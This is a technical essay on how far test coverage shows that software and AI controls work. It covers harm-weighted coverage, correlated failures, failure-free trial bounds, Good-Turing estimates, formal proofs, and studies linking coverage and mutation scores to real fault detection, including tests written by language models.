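A count of faulty controls treats them all as equally serious. Suppose that the five untested controls guard 60% of the expected harm, meaning the losses that the controls would prevent in a year if they all worked. The percentage changes if each control counts in proportion to the harm it guards against:

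coverage weighted by harm = expected harm guarded by tested controls ÷ expected harm guarded by all controls

Weighted coverage is 40% instead of 95%. Somebody has to estimate the harm, and the estimate may be far off. But even if the five controls guarded against only 30% of it, weighted coverage would be 70%, still well below 95%.

Even if controls are weighted by the losses they prevent, the detection rate of the tests still matters. Suppose the controls together guard against $1 million of losses a year, and a faulty control prevents nothing. The five untested controls guard against $600,000 of that and each has a 10% chance of a fault, so the expected loss from them is $60,000. The 95 tested controls add about $4,400 if the tests were strong and $28,900 if they were weak. A company with weak tests could retest all 95 with strong ones and lower its expected loss by about $24,500, assuming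 they all passed again. If it instead ran strong tests on the five untested controls and they all passed, its expected loss would fall by about $53,400.

Faults in ordinary software vary just as much in importance. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester who found and fixed all of those faults would have hardly reduced the risk, despite removing about a third of the total.

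### Shared causes

The calculation assumes that all the controls have the same prior chance of a fault, that faults occur independently, and that tests miss them independently. If the prior chances differ, the same formula works for each control with its own numbers. But if faults or missed detections share a cause, the answer can change completely.

Suppose first that the same script runs all 95 tests. The average detection rate is still 90%, but now the script has a 90% chance of catching every fault and a 10% chance of missing every fault. If the script works, all 95 tests pass only if all 95 controls are sound, which has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. If the script is broken, all 95 tests pass whether or not the controls are sound. After 95 passes, the script is therefore almost certainly broken, and the expected number of faulty controls is nearly 10.

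The controls might instead share a component, such as the service that identifies the customer for each of them. Suppose this component has a 10% chance of being broken, in which case all 100 controls are faulty, and the tests have a 90% chance of exposing the problem and otherwise all miss it. If every test passes, the expected number of faulty controls is 1.1, which looks slightly better than before, but it now comes entirely from a 1.1% chance that the company has no working controls.

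| What the controls or tests share | Expected faulty controls after a clean sweep | Chance that all 100 are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | practically zero |
| One test script | 10.0 | practically zero |
| One component, which the tests all catch or all miss | 1.1 | 1.1% |

Shared causes can also make test results more informative. If the controls shared a component and each test had an independent chance of detecting a fault in it, 95 passes would make a fault extremely unlikely. This would also raise confidence in the five untested controls.

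Engineers have run into this problem with backup programs. Separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote, so that a mistake in one does no damage. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that if three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain how this can happen even when the teams don't copy each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard for the other versions too.

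Layered controls have the same weakness. If the shop's filter and the employee who reviews payments each miss 1 bad refund in 100, then 1 in 10,000 gets past both when their misses are independent, but 1 in 100 does when they miss the same ones. Testing each layer separately can't show how often their misses overlap, and testing them together may take too long. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but actually do so once in 10 million. Engineers could run them for 100 years and would most likely never see them fail together.

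### Failure-free trials

There is a kind of test result that does put a limit on a failure rate. The shop could take 300 refund requests at random from those its customers really make, run them through the whole system, and have someone check every outcome. By Hamlet and Taylor's formula, if the system failed on a share θ of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − θ)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

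(1 − θ)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so θ ≈ 0.01

After 300 trials with no failures, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the system fails on less than about 1% of requests. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean run of 300 would happen at most about 5% of the time. When no trial fails, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 clean trials give 0.1%. If one of the 300 trials fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

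This result doesn't depend on a list of controls. All 300 requests might pass through the same few lines of code, and the limit would still hold, because it concerns what happens in use. For the same reason, it gives little information about unusual cases. If 1 real request in 50 is for exactly $100, 300 trials will almost certainly expose the fault in the original filter. If only 1 in 5,000 is, the trials have a 94% chance of missing the fault, and the system fails on far fewer than 1% of requests. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the losses, which the failure rate doesn't measure.

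The trials have to be independent, they have to resemble real use, and someone has to judge every outcome correctly. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can meaningfully quantify software reliability in at least one case but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a company that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Some standards do encourage it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

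### Very rare failures

Hamlet and Taylor calculate that establishing a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million trials without a failure. If an AI agent could cause a disaster in 1 of every 10 million conversations, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million conversations without a disaster. A company could generate that many automatically, but it would also need an automatic way to judge them (an oracle), which Hamlet and Taylor point out testers usually lack.

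Aircraft software has to meet still higher targets. Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a rate of one failure per billion hours would give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

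Systems that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and each took a tenth of a second to test, the million years of testing would shrink to 16 days. They warn that slow systems generally take longer per input, and that checking the answers takes time too. But some safeguards come close to having such rare inputs and quick tests. A company could run thousands of drills in a week on an emergency shutdown that it expects to use once a year.

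Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause failures most often turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system, whose average time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, a person with no prior opinion who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours at 50%. To give it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, that person would need to have seen it run for a billion hours without a failure. Anyone who claims more is relying on other grounds, such as the quality of the design or the developers. Those grounds are often real, but a good record supports them less than it seems to. By their formula, a development method that has succeeded 10 times out of 10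 has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next attempt.

### Changed conditions and adaptive attackers

A failure rate applies to a particular system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini stress that engineers can't test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it will be in another, and note that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to regain confidence is to run the program for a long time again. If the shop's supplier replaces the AI model behind the agent, the 300 clean trials of the old agent may still be a reason for optimism about the new one, but they don't establish the 1% limit for it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability has to be explicit, because no system is dependable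 in every respect and under all conditions.

Attackers change the conditions deliberately. Suppose a strangely worded request makes the agent pay out, and 1 ordinary customer in 100,000 happens to use that wording. The shop will almost certainly see no failures in 300 trials, and its 1% limit on the failure rate will be correct for ordinary customers. But a fraudster who discovers the wording will use it every time, and the agent will fail on nearly all of those requests. Including last year's attacks in the trials helps only against people who repeat them. Measuring how much time and skill an attacker needs to succeed is probably more informative for this kind of risk, but the formula for failure-free trials doesn't apply to measures of effort.

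### Faults seen only once

How often each kind of failure appears in testing gives some information about the kinds not yet found. Suppose the shop runs 2,000 random conversations with its agent and finds 15 kinds of failure. If each kind appeared dozens of times, there are probably few left to find, but if many appeared only once, there are probably others that happened not to appear.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this intuition into an estimate during their wartime codebreaking:

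chance that the next trial shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of trials

If 6 of the 15 kinds of failure appeared only once in the shop's 2,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%. This works because exactly 6 of the recorded conversations show a kind of failure that is absent from all the others. Each of those 6 would have shown a new kind to someone who had already seen the other 1,999, and the next conversation should be about as likely to do so as one picked at random from the record.

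The computer scientist Marcel Böhme has applied this reasoning to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme treats each input as a specimen and the path it takes through the program as its species. If 10 million inputs have turned up 50 paths that only one input took, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 5 in a million. If no input has crashed the program yet, and a crash would count as a new species, this is also a rough ceiling on the chance that the next input causes the first crash.

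Such an estimate is more useful than a coverage percentage in one respect, because it doesn't require a complete list of the kinds of failure. But it gives only the probability of meeting a new kind, not its severity, which could range from a misspelt apology to a million-dollar payment. It also assumes that the inputs keep coming from the same source. Many fuzzers bias the estimate by learning as they go and concentrating on promising inputs, and no fuzzer chooses inputs the way customers do. If no kind appears exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic, and the limit of 3 divided by the number of trials is safer.

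### Machine-checked proof

All of these methods rely on a sample of inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input. An engineer states a property in mathematical language, and a person or, increasingly, an AI model writes a proof that the program has it. A small, trusted program then checks each step.

Until recently, such proofs took experts years and were impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The team turned the expected outcomes of existing fuzz tests into properties to prove. For 239 entry points, the places where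 a fuzz test feeds data into a library, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Fuzzers could have tried only a tiny share of those inputs. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. According to EconoTimes, it doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries. For example, a library could always return the wrong answer without ever crashing.

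In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini worried that a proof might contain a mistake, and that it concerns a formal description rather than the product in the real world. Automatic checking has since made mistakes in proofs much less likely. They thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Proofs about the compiled code of real libraries go far beyond that, but they still concern a formal description. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system.

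An engineer could try to prove that the shop's filter escalates every refund of at least $100. The proof would fail on the original code, which doesn't escalate a refund of exactly $100, and would succeed once somebody corrected the code. But if the engineer repeated the programmer's mistake and wrote "more than $100" in the property, the proof would succeed on the faulty filter. Even the corrected filter, with a correct proof, would still pay out split refunds.

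In the calculation with 100 controls, a proof raises the detection rate to 100% for violations of the stated property. It doesn't help detect failures in controls that nobody has examined or harms that the property leaves out. A property is also much easier to state for a filter than for the AI agent behind it. "Escalate every refund of at least $100" can be written as one line of mathematics, but nobody has a comparable definition of a customer who doesn't deserve a refund.

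## Experiments on coverage and faults found

In the calculation with 100 controls, the expected number of faults depended heavily on the tests' detection rate, which is much harder to measure than coverage. If the two rose together closely enough, a reader could estimate the detection rate from coverage. Software researchers have run experiments on this relationship since the early 1990s.

Most of the experiments follow a procedure that Inozemtseva and Holmes describe in their review of earlier work. Researchers take a program with known faults, put together many test suites for it, measure each suite's coverage, and count the faults each suite detects. The faults can be mutants, which a tool plants in the program, or real mistakes that developers made and later fixed. A tool can easily plant thousands of mutants, but they may not resemble real mistakes. Real faults are more convincing, but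 isolating them takes a lot of manual work.

Groce and colleagues argue that good evidence would need many kinds of program, test suites made in many ways, and large numbers of real faults. None of the four studies at the centre of the debate has all three. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) reports that other papers had cited those four more than 800 times by August 2020. Two of the studies seem to contradict each other on whether coverage predicts how many mutants a test suite kills. The other two seem to contradict each other on whether killing mutants predicts finding real faults. People or conventional tools wrote the tests in all four, whereas a 2026 replication used AI-written tests.

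### Coverage and planted faults

Both studies of coverage report Kendall's τ (tau), which measures how well two rankings agree. Researchers rank the suites once by coverage and once by mutants killed, and look at every possible pair of suites:

τ = share of pairs in the same order in both rankings − share in opposite orders

A τ of 1 means the suite with higher coverage always kills more mutants, and 0 means it does so half the time. Groce and colleagues point out that even 0.30 would be useful, because the suite with higher coverage would then be about twice as likely to be better as worse.

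Nearly all earlier experiments had used programs of under 6,000 lines. Inozemtseva and Holmes wanted programs of realistic size, so they chose five open-source Java programs with 80,000 to 724,000 lines each. They drew tests at random from those the developers had written to make 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10 tests, and so on, up to 3,000 tests where a program had enough. This gave them 31,000 suites.

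Across test suites of all sizes, the correlation (τ) between line coverage and mutants killed was between 0.81 and 0.95. But larger suites normally have higher coverage and also kill more mutants, so the number of tests might explain both. The researchers therefore compared suites only with others of the same size, and the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, a library for working with Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. The researchers concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but makes a poor target.

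Stricter kinds of coverage did not predict fault detection any better. Line coverage, branch coverage and a more demanding variant of MC/DC were closely correlated, with a τ of about 0.9 between any two. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the MC/DC requirement for aircraft software may add cost without adding quality. Their evidence is weak, because the rule demands 100% coverage and their random suites rarely came close. Some earlier studies had found that coverage matters only at very high levels.

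Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, compared different projects instead of different suites for the same program, reasoning that a developer usually has one suite and wants to know if it is good enough. They started with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which only 729 had any tests. Many of those failed to build, took over an hour to analyse or failed their own tests, which left 232 projects for the main comparison. Line coverage predicted mutants killed with a τ of 0.82, better than branch or path coverage did. For 217 tool-generated suites, τ was 0.54. Adding project size or complexity to line coverage did not improve the prediction.

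They also report an R² of 0.94 for line coverage and mutants killed. They forced their fitted line through zero, so this R² measures the improvement over guessing that every suite kills no mutants, rather than the usual share of variation explained. That guess is very bad, which makes the high R² less impressive than it looks. Among the 41 projects with at least 80% line coverage, the range companies like to advertise, R² was slightly higher, at 0.95, but τ fell to 0.46. Line coverage was therefore a much weaker guide to which of two suites was better in that range.

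Some of the correlation also follows almost directly from how the mutation tool planted mutants. It planted them almost in proportion to the number of lines, so a suite that skips a tenth of the lines can kill at most about nine-tenths of the mutants. The projects' own suites killed about 87% of the maximum that their coverage allowed.

Real faults may not be spread so evenly. Groce and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, warn that coverage may therefore track mutants better than real faults. They add that coverage may not track real faults even if it tracks mutants and mutants track real faults. If both correlations were 0.7, the correlation between coverage and real faults could still be about zero.

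### Mutants and real faults

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues looked for real faults in the histories of five Java programs. They began with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and kept the 357 faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. They built 480 pairs of test suites from the developers' tests. The two suites in each pair differed by one new or improved test, and only the suite with that test detected the fault.

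The test that revealed the fault raised the mutation score in 75% of the pairs, but line coverage in only 46%. For 73% of the faults, a test that revealed the fault also killed at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. Better mutation tools could probably have raised this share to about 83%. For the remaining 17%, Just and colleagues could not think of a suitable mutation, mostly because the developers had used the wrong algorithm.

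One of those faults was in code that had to check whether either of two whole numbers was zero. The programmer multiplied them and checked whether the product was zero. This works in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits gets zero for 65,536 × 65,536. A tool that makes small random changes to correct code is unlikely to produce a mistake like this one.

Just and colleagues also used three tools to generate 35,141 test suites. The correlation between mutation score and detection of real faults was usually moderate or strong, and in four of the five programs it was significantly stronger than the correlation for line coverage. To make sure that coverage alone didn't explain this, they compared suites that detected a fault with suites that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The suite that detected the fault had the higher mutation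 score with a probability of about 66% to 81%, depending on the program.

Groce and colleagues consider this a good start, but object that it mainly shows that suites that detect more faults also kill more mutants. A developer needs to know the reverse, whether a suite that kills more mutants will also detect more faults. A new test could kill ten more mutants without revealing any real fault, and the 480 pairs don't show how often this happens, because every pair includes a test that did reveal one.

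In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues reused 231 of the 357 faults and added 68 from four C programs. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with a large number of generated ones. They drew 10,000 suites of random sizes from the pool, then 10,000 at each of 20 fixed sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the pool. With random sizes, most correlations between mutation score and detection of the fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. With fixed sizes, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. The researchers concluded that the stronger correlations in earlier work were largely an effect of suite size.

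At each fixed size, they also compared the top tenth of suites by mutation score to all suites of that size. For 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults, the high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault. In those cases, their advantage averaged 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. The advantage for C is very large, even though the correlations suggest a weak relationship.

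Most mutants seem to have little to do with any particular fault. For at least half of the faults, some mutant imitated the fault almost perfectly, meaning that nearly the same tests detected both. But only about 1% of all mutants behaved even roughly like the fault under study. A mutation score counts the other 99% equally, so two suites' scores can differ by several points even when the suites detect the same fault-like mutants.

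| Study | Suites compared | What it correlates | Suite size ignored | Suite size fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inozemtseva and Holmes | 31,000 random suites for 5 programs | Line coverage and mutants killed | 0.81 to 0.95 | About 0 to 0.85 |
| Gopinath and colleagues | One suite for each of 232 projects | Line coverage and mutants killed | 0.82 | Not measured |
| Just and colleagues | 35,141 generated suites for 5 programs | Mutation score and real faults | Mostly moderate or strong | Not measured |
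| Papadakis and colleagues | Random suites for 9 programs | Mutation score and real faults | Mostly 0.35 to 0.75 | About 0.05 to 0.20 |

### Should suite size be fixed?

Chen and colleagues, including Gopinath, Holmes and Just, set out to explain these contradictions, so the group had people from both sides of the dispute about coverage. Nobody from Papadakis's team joined, but that team discussed its work with the group and shared its data.

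Their main argument is that suite size, the number of tests, isn't a confounder. A confounder is a factor that influences two things and makes them look connected. For instance, older children have bigger feet and read better, so shoe size correlates with reading ability until we compare only children of the same age. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated suite size as a confounder, like age in this example.

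However, adding tests is one of the main ways developers raise coverage. If the new tests detect faults because they run new code, then adding tests works through coverage, and holding the number of tests fixed removes much of the effect that the researchers want to measure. A correlation that shrinks when the number of tests is fixed fits this explanation as well as the other one. It also fits a third, in which developers who care about quality write more tests, cover more code and detect more faults. Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

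Holding the number of tests fixed is also strange, because developers don't aim for a particular number and what counts as one test is arbitrary. A programmer can merge ten tests into one without changing what they check. The blog post *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* makes a similar point in response to Inozemtseva and Holmes, noting that copying every test doubles the size of a suite but doesn't change its coverage or effectiveness.

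In the study by Just and colleagues, the tool JCrasher generated suites averaging about 48,000 tests, and 0.6% of those suites detected the fault. Another tool, EvoSuite, averaged 68 tests per suite, and 22% of its suites detected the fault. JCrasher's tests are designed only to make programs crash, so they detect few other mistakes. The number of tests therefore does not explain the difference in detection.

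Fixing the size also reduces the variation in coverage. Suppose that every extra point of coverage adds 0.9 points to the mutation score, and that everything else adds random variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. Across a wide range of projects, coverage might have a standard deviation of 25 points, and its Pearson correlation with the mutation score would be 0.98. Among suites of 100 tests for one program, coverage might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the correlation would be 0.34, even though an extra point of coverage still adds 0.9 points. This difference in variation could explain much of the gap between the results of Gopinath and colleagues, who compared very different projects, and those of Inozemtseva and Holmes, who compared similar suites for the same program.

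The blog post also criticises one of the two scores that Inozemtseva and Holmes used. They calculated the share of all mutants that a suite killed, and the share it killed of the mutants in code it ran. If every test killed every mutant it reached, every suite would score 100% on the second measure, whatever its coverage, and the correlation with coverage would disappear. This objection is fair, but the post is wrong to say that the correlation dropped only on that measure. It also dropped for the share of all mutants killed, although there it usually stayed moderate.

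Inozemtseva and Holmes were still right to worry about test suite size. A developer with time for 20 more tests would like to know whether choosing them by coverage finds more faults than choosing them at random. Chen and colleagues agree that this is a good question and use a different experiment to answer it.

### The ceiling on a yes/no correlation

There is a separate problem with the correlations that Papadakis and colleagues calculated. A suite either detects a particular fault or misses it, while a mutation score can take many values. The correlation between a yes/no outcome and a score like this can't reach 1, even if the score predicts the outcome perfectly. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Chen and colleagues give the highest possible correlation as:

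r_max = exp(−z² ÷ 2) ÷ √(2πp(1 − p))

Here p is the share of suites that detect the fault, and z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the values above it.

The formula describes the best case, in which every suite above some mutation score detects the fault and every suite below it misses the fault. If half of the suites detect the fault, z is 0 and the ceiling is 0.80. If 90% or 10% do, the ceiling is 0.58. If 99% do, it is 0.27. The ceiling falls because the scores of the 99% still vary a lot, while their outcomes are all the same. A correlation of 0.27 would usually be labelled weak, but in this case it would mean that the mutation score predicted every outcome correctly.

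Chen and colleagues illustrate this with Closure-100, a real fault in a program called Closure Compiler. The pool for this fault has 6,068 tests, and 23 of them reveal it. A random suite with a tenth of the pool contains about 607 tests. Each of the 23 revealing tests has a 90% chance of being left out, so the chance that the suite misses the fault is about:

0.9²³ ≈ 0.09

About 91% of such suites therefore detect the fault, and the ceiling is 0.56. The correlation that Chen and colleagues observed was 0.31, which looks weak on a scale that ends at 1 but is more than half of the possible maximum. The same formulas give the detection chances and ceilings for the other sizes they report:

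| Suite size, as a share of the pool | Chance of detecting the fault | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 98% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The observed correlation falls by almost three quarters from the top row to the bottom row, but it stays between 54% and 60% of the maximum in every row. So it seems to fall mainly because the maximum falls, not because mutation scores become less informative. This is only a rough check. Chen and colleagues warn against routinely correcting correlations by dividing by the maximum, because its exact value depends on how the scores are distributed.

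Other faults are more extreme. For Chart-24, 42% of the tests in the pool reveal the fault, so every random suite of the sizes in the table detected it. The correlation can't be calculated when the outcome doesn't vary, so the researchers recorded it as zero. Only one test in the pool reveals Lang-51. The correlation for this fault was 0.39 when the sizes varied, and between 0.57 and 0.70 at the fixed sizes in the table. Chen and colleagues argue that if size were a confounder, fixing it should weaken the correlation for every fault, yet for Lang-51 it made the correlation stronger.

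The averages that Papadakis and colleagues reported at fixed sizes thus combine faults with very different ceilings. Even when suites contain a tenth of the pool, 15% of the 231 Java faults have a ceiling below 0.1. This criticism is convincing, but it doesn't affect the advantage they found for suites with high mutation scores, because they didn't use correlations to find it. It also doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of mutants killed rather than a yes/no outcome, so only the arguments about suite size count against their result.

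### Choosing tests by coverage, by mutants or at random

To compare the methods fairly, Chen and colleagues imitated a developer who picks each test for a reason. For each of the 231 Java faults, they went through the developers' existing tests in random order and kept a test only if it ran some code that the earlier ones hadn't. They stopped when no remaining test could add coverage. They did this 100 times per fault, then did the same but kept a test only if it killed a mutant that the earlier ones hadn't. At every step they calculated the probability that the same number of randomly chosen tests would detect the fault.

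Choosing tests by coverage or by using mutants worked better than choosing them at random, so a developer with time for 20 more tests would do better with either method. The benefit of coverage therefore doesn't come only from having more tests. As long as there was new code to cover, tests chosen by coverage did at least as well on average as the same number chosen using mutants.

However, coverage gives no further guidance once a suite runs all the code that the existing tests can reach. Many mutants are usually still undetected at that point, so they can guide the choice of tests for much longer. The best method overall was to choose tests by coverage first and then by mutants. Google's engineers similarly use mutants after coverage.

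Chen and colleagues also propose a measure called probabilistic coupling, the probability that a test which achieves a given goal also detects a given fault. The shop's original filter goes wrong only at exactly $100. If all amounts from $1 to $100 are equally likely, running the line that pays has a coupling of 1% with this fault. Killing the mutant that replaces "greater than" with "at least" has a coupling of 100%, because only a test at $100 can kill it.

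A coupling is a detection rate for one goal and one fault. An organisation could ask a similar question about each control on its list: if this control were broken, how likely would the planned test be to show it?

### Tests written only to raise coverage

Chen and colleagues chose from tests that developers had already written, presumably with sensible inputs and useful checks. Tests that a tool generates only to reach a coverage target may have neither. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gay, Staats and colleagues used such tools to generate test suites for critical systems that satisfied criteria such as branch coverage and MC/DC, and compared them with random suites of the same size.

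The random suites often detected at least as many faults as the suites generated for coverage, though results varied widely between systems. Coverage worked better for selecting tests than for generating them. When the researchers generated many random tests and kept a subset that still reached full coverage, the subset could detect more faults than the suites generated for coverage.

One reason is that a wrong value inside a program doesn't always change the result. Suppose the shop's filter works out whether an account is new, then escalates the refund if the account is new *or* the amount is $100 or more. A test with a new account and a $200 refund runs the code that works out the account's age, but it passes even if the age is wrong, because the amount alone is enough to escalate the refund. MC/DC prevents this masking within a single decision, but in a larger program a wrong value may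 pass through several later steps, and any of them can hide it before it reaches an output that somebody checks. Gay, Staats and colleagues also tried a stricter version of MC/DC that requires a condition's effect to reach an output, and suites generated for it could beat random ones.

Groce and colleagues, citing earlier work by Staats, describe the MC/DC requirement for aircraft software as a "perhaps troubling" use of coverage. The rule is more sensible than this suggests, because engineers are supposed to test against the requirements before they measure MC/DC, which is close to the use of coverage that did well in the experiments. The danger is that a team with a good test generator could skip the requirements-based tests and still report 100% MC/DC.

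Similarly, a company that mainly wants to mark every AI control as tested has a reason to choose the quickest test for each one. For a rule that employees must review certain refunds, that test might be a single obvious case that any employee would get right.

### The same percentage with different detection rates

The experiments give good reasons to measure coverage. A suite can't detect a mistake in a line it never runs, so low coverage is a reliable sign of a gap. On average, suites with higher coverage also detect more mistakes, and tests chosen for coverage detect more than the same number of random tests. But the experiments don't provide a way to convert a coverage percentage into a detection rate.

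The clearest evidence comes from the 480 pairs of test suites that Just and colleagues built. In 258 of them, both suites had the same line coverage, but only one detected the real fault. A developer who kept only the tests that raise coverage would have discarded the test that detected it.

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when they shortened test suites. They took suites that detected a fault and removed tests while preserving full coverage. The shorter suites were substantially less likely to detect the fault. When they instead preserved the set of mutants killed, most of the shortened suites still detected it.

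How well coverage predicts fault detection also depends on the kind of test and how long testing has run. Gopinath and colleagues describe an experiment by Cai and Lyu in which coverage explained 94% of the variation in mutants killed for tests of exceptional situations, but less than 5% for tests of normal operation. They also cite a study of random testing by Wei, Meyer and Oriol, in which branch coverage and the number of faults found rose together at first. Later, coverage levelled off while the tests kept finding faults, and the correlation became very weak.

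A customer comparing two companies' control coverage is in roughly the same position as Gopinath and colleagues, who compared projects, but the researchers had two advantages. They used the same tools to count the lines in every project, whereas each company writes its own list of controls. Their projects also ranged from almost no coverage to nearly full coverage, and the ranking became much less reliable among those above 80%. If one company has tested 40% of its controls and another 95%, the customer has good reason to ask the first about the untested 60%. If the figures are 93% and 97%, the customer would learn more by asking both what their tests were and how many faults they found.

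## Experiments where AI writes the tests or is tested

AI affects what engineers can learn from a coverage percentage in two ways. A language model can write a dozen tests for a piece of code within seconds, and it usually works from the code, whereas people often start from what the code is supposed to do. Engineers also have to test AI systems, and much of an AI system's behaviour doesn't depend on which lines of code run.

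### Tests from eleven language models

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) revisited the experiments of Inozemtseva and Holmes and of Papadakis and colleagues, using tests written by language models. They chose 318 Java methods, which are named blocks of code, from a public collection of real bugs. Each method came in a faulty version and a version that developers had corrected. Eleven models wrote tests for both versions. Two of the models did this once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, which made 13 settings in all. Together, these settings produced 8,268 test suites containing 101,123 tests.

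The researchers counted a bug as detected if at least one test in a suite passed on the corrected method and failed on the faulty one. They first looked at tests the models wrote from the corrected code. Developers keep such tests to notice when a later change breaks something.

To compare models, they calculated each setting's average coverage and the share of bugs its tests detected, which gave 13 data points. To study a single model, they drew 100 methods at random, recorded the same two figures for that model's tests, and repeated this 1,000 times. They also did the random draws with all the models' tests pooled. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

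| Correlation with bugs detected | Across 13 settings | All models pooled | Within one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.39 | Typically below 0.2 |
| Line coverage | 0.62 | 0.37 | Typically below 0.2 |
| Mutation score | 0.86 | 0.48 | Below 0.4 |

Someone choosing between models could therefore learn a lot from their average branch coverage, but a team that has already chosen a model would learn much less from the coverage of its suites. This may be partly because average coverage over 100 methods varies little between random draws, so luck in which bugs a draw contains matters more.

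The 0.86 correlation is also uncertain. If the 13 points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.96, but two models appear twice, so the points aren't fully independent. The result also depends on how the researchers combined the methods. When they added up all the branches instead of averaging the methods' percentages, which gave long methods more weight, the correlation was 0.54 and no longer statistically significant.

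The number of tests mattered less than in the older experiments. When Zhao and colleagues kept exactly 5 or 10 tests per method, the correlation for branch coverage across models stayed at 0.86, but it fell to 0.68 with 3 tests. They suggest that a model writes more tests for methods with more behaviour to check, whereas the older experiments drew suites at random from one large pool.

### Coverage near 100%

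Coverage can only help people choose between test suites if it varies. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) gave ten model configurations four prompts and had them write tests for 100 Python classes, which are bundles of data and related functions, producing 4,000 suites. For every combination of model and prompt, the median line and branch coverage of the suites that ran was 100%.

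Average mutation scores still ranged from 84% to 96%. Across the suites that ran, the mutation score had a correlation of 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage. These correlations are low partly because coverage hardly varied. Longer suites tended to have lower mutation scores, with a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of lines of test code.

The condition "that ran" matters because only 2,099 of the 4,000 suites completed mutation testing. DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest average mutation score, 96.2% with one of the prompts, but that average covered only 7 of the 100 classes. GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning averaged 90.2% over 78 classes with the same prompt. Counting suites that didn't run as killing no mutants lowers the averages to about 7% for DeepSeek Reasoner and 70% for GPT-5.2.

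Counting every failed suite as zero can also be unfair. Most of the failures of Anthropic's Claude models occurred because the prompt sometimes gave the class name with the wrong capitalization and the models copied it. An engineer could fix that in a minute. Al-Ahmad and colleagues therefore report the mutation score separately from the share of suites that ran, and a reader needs both.

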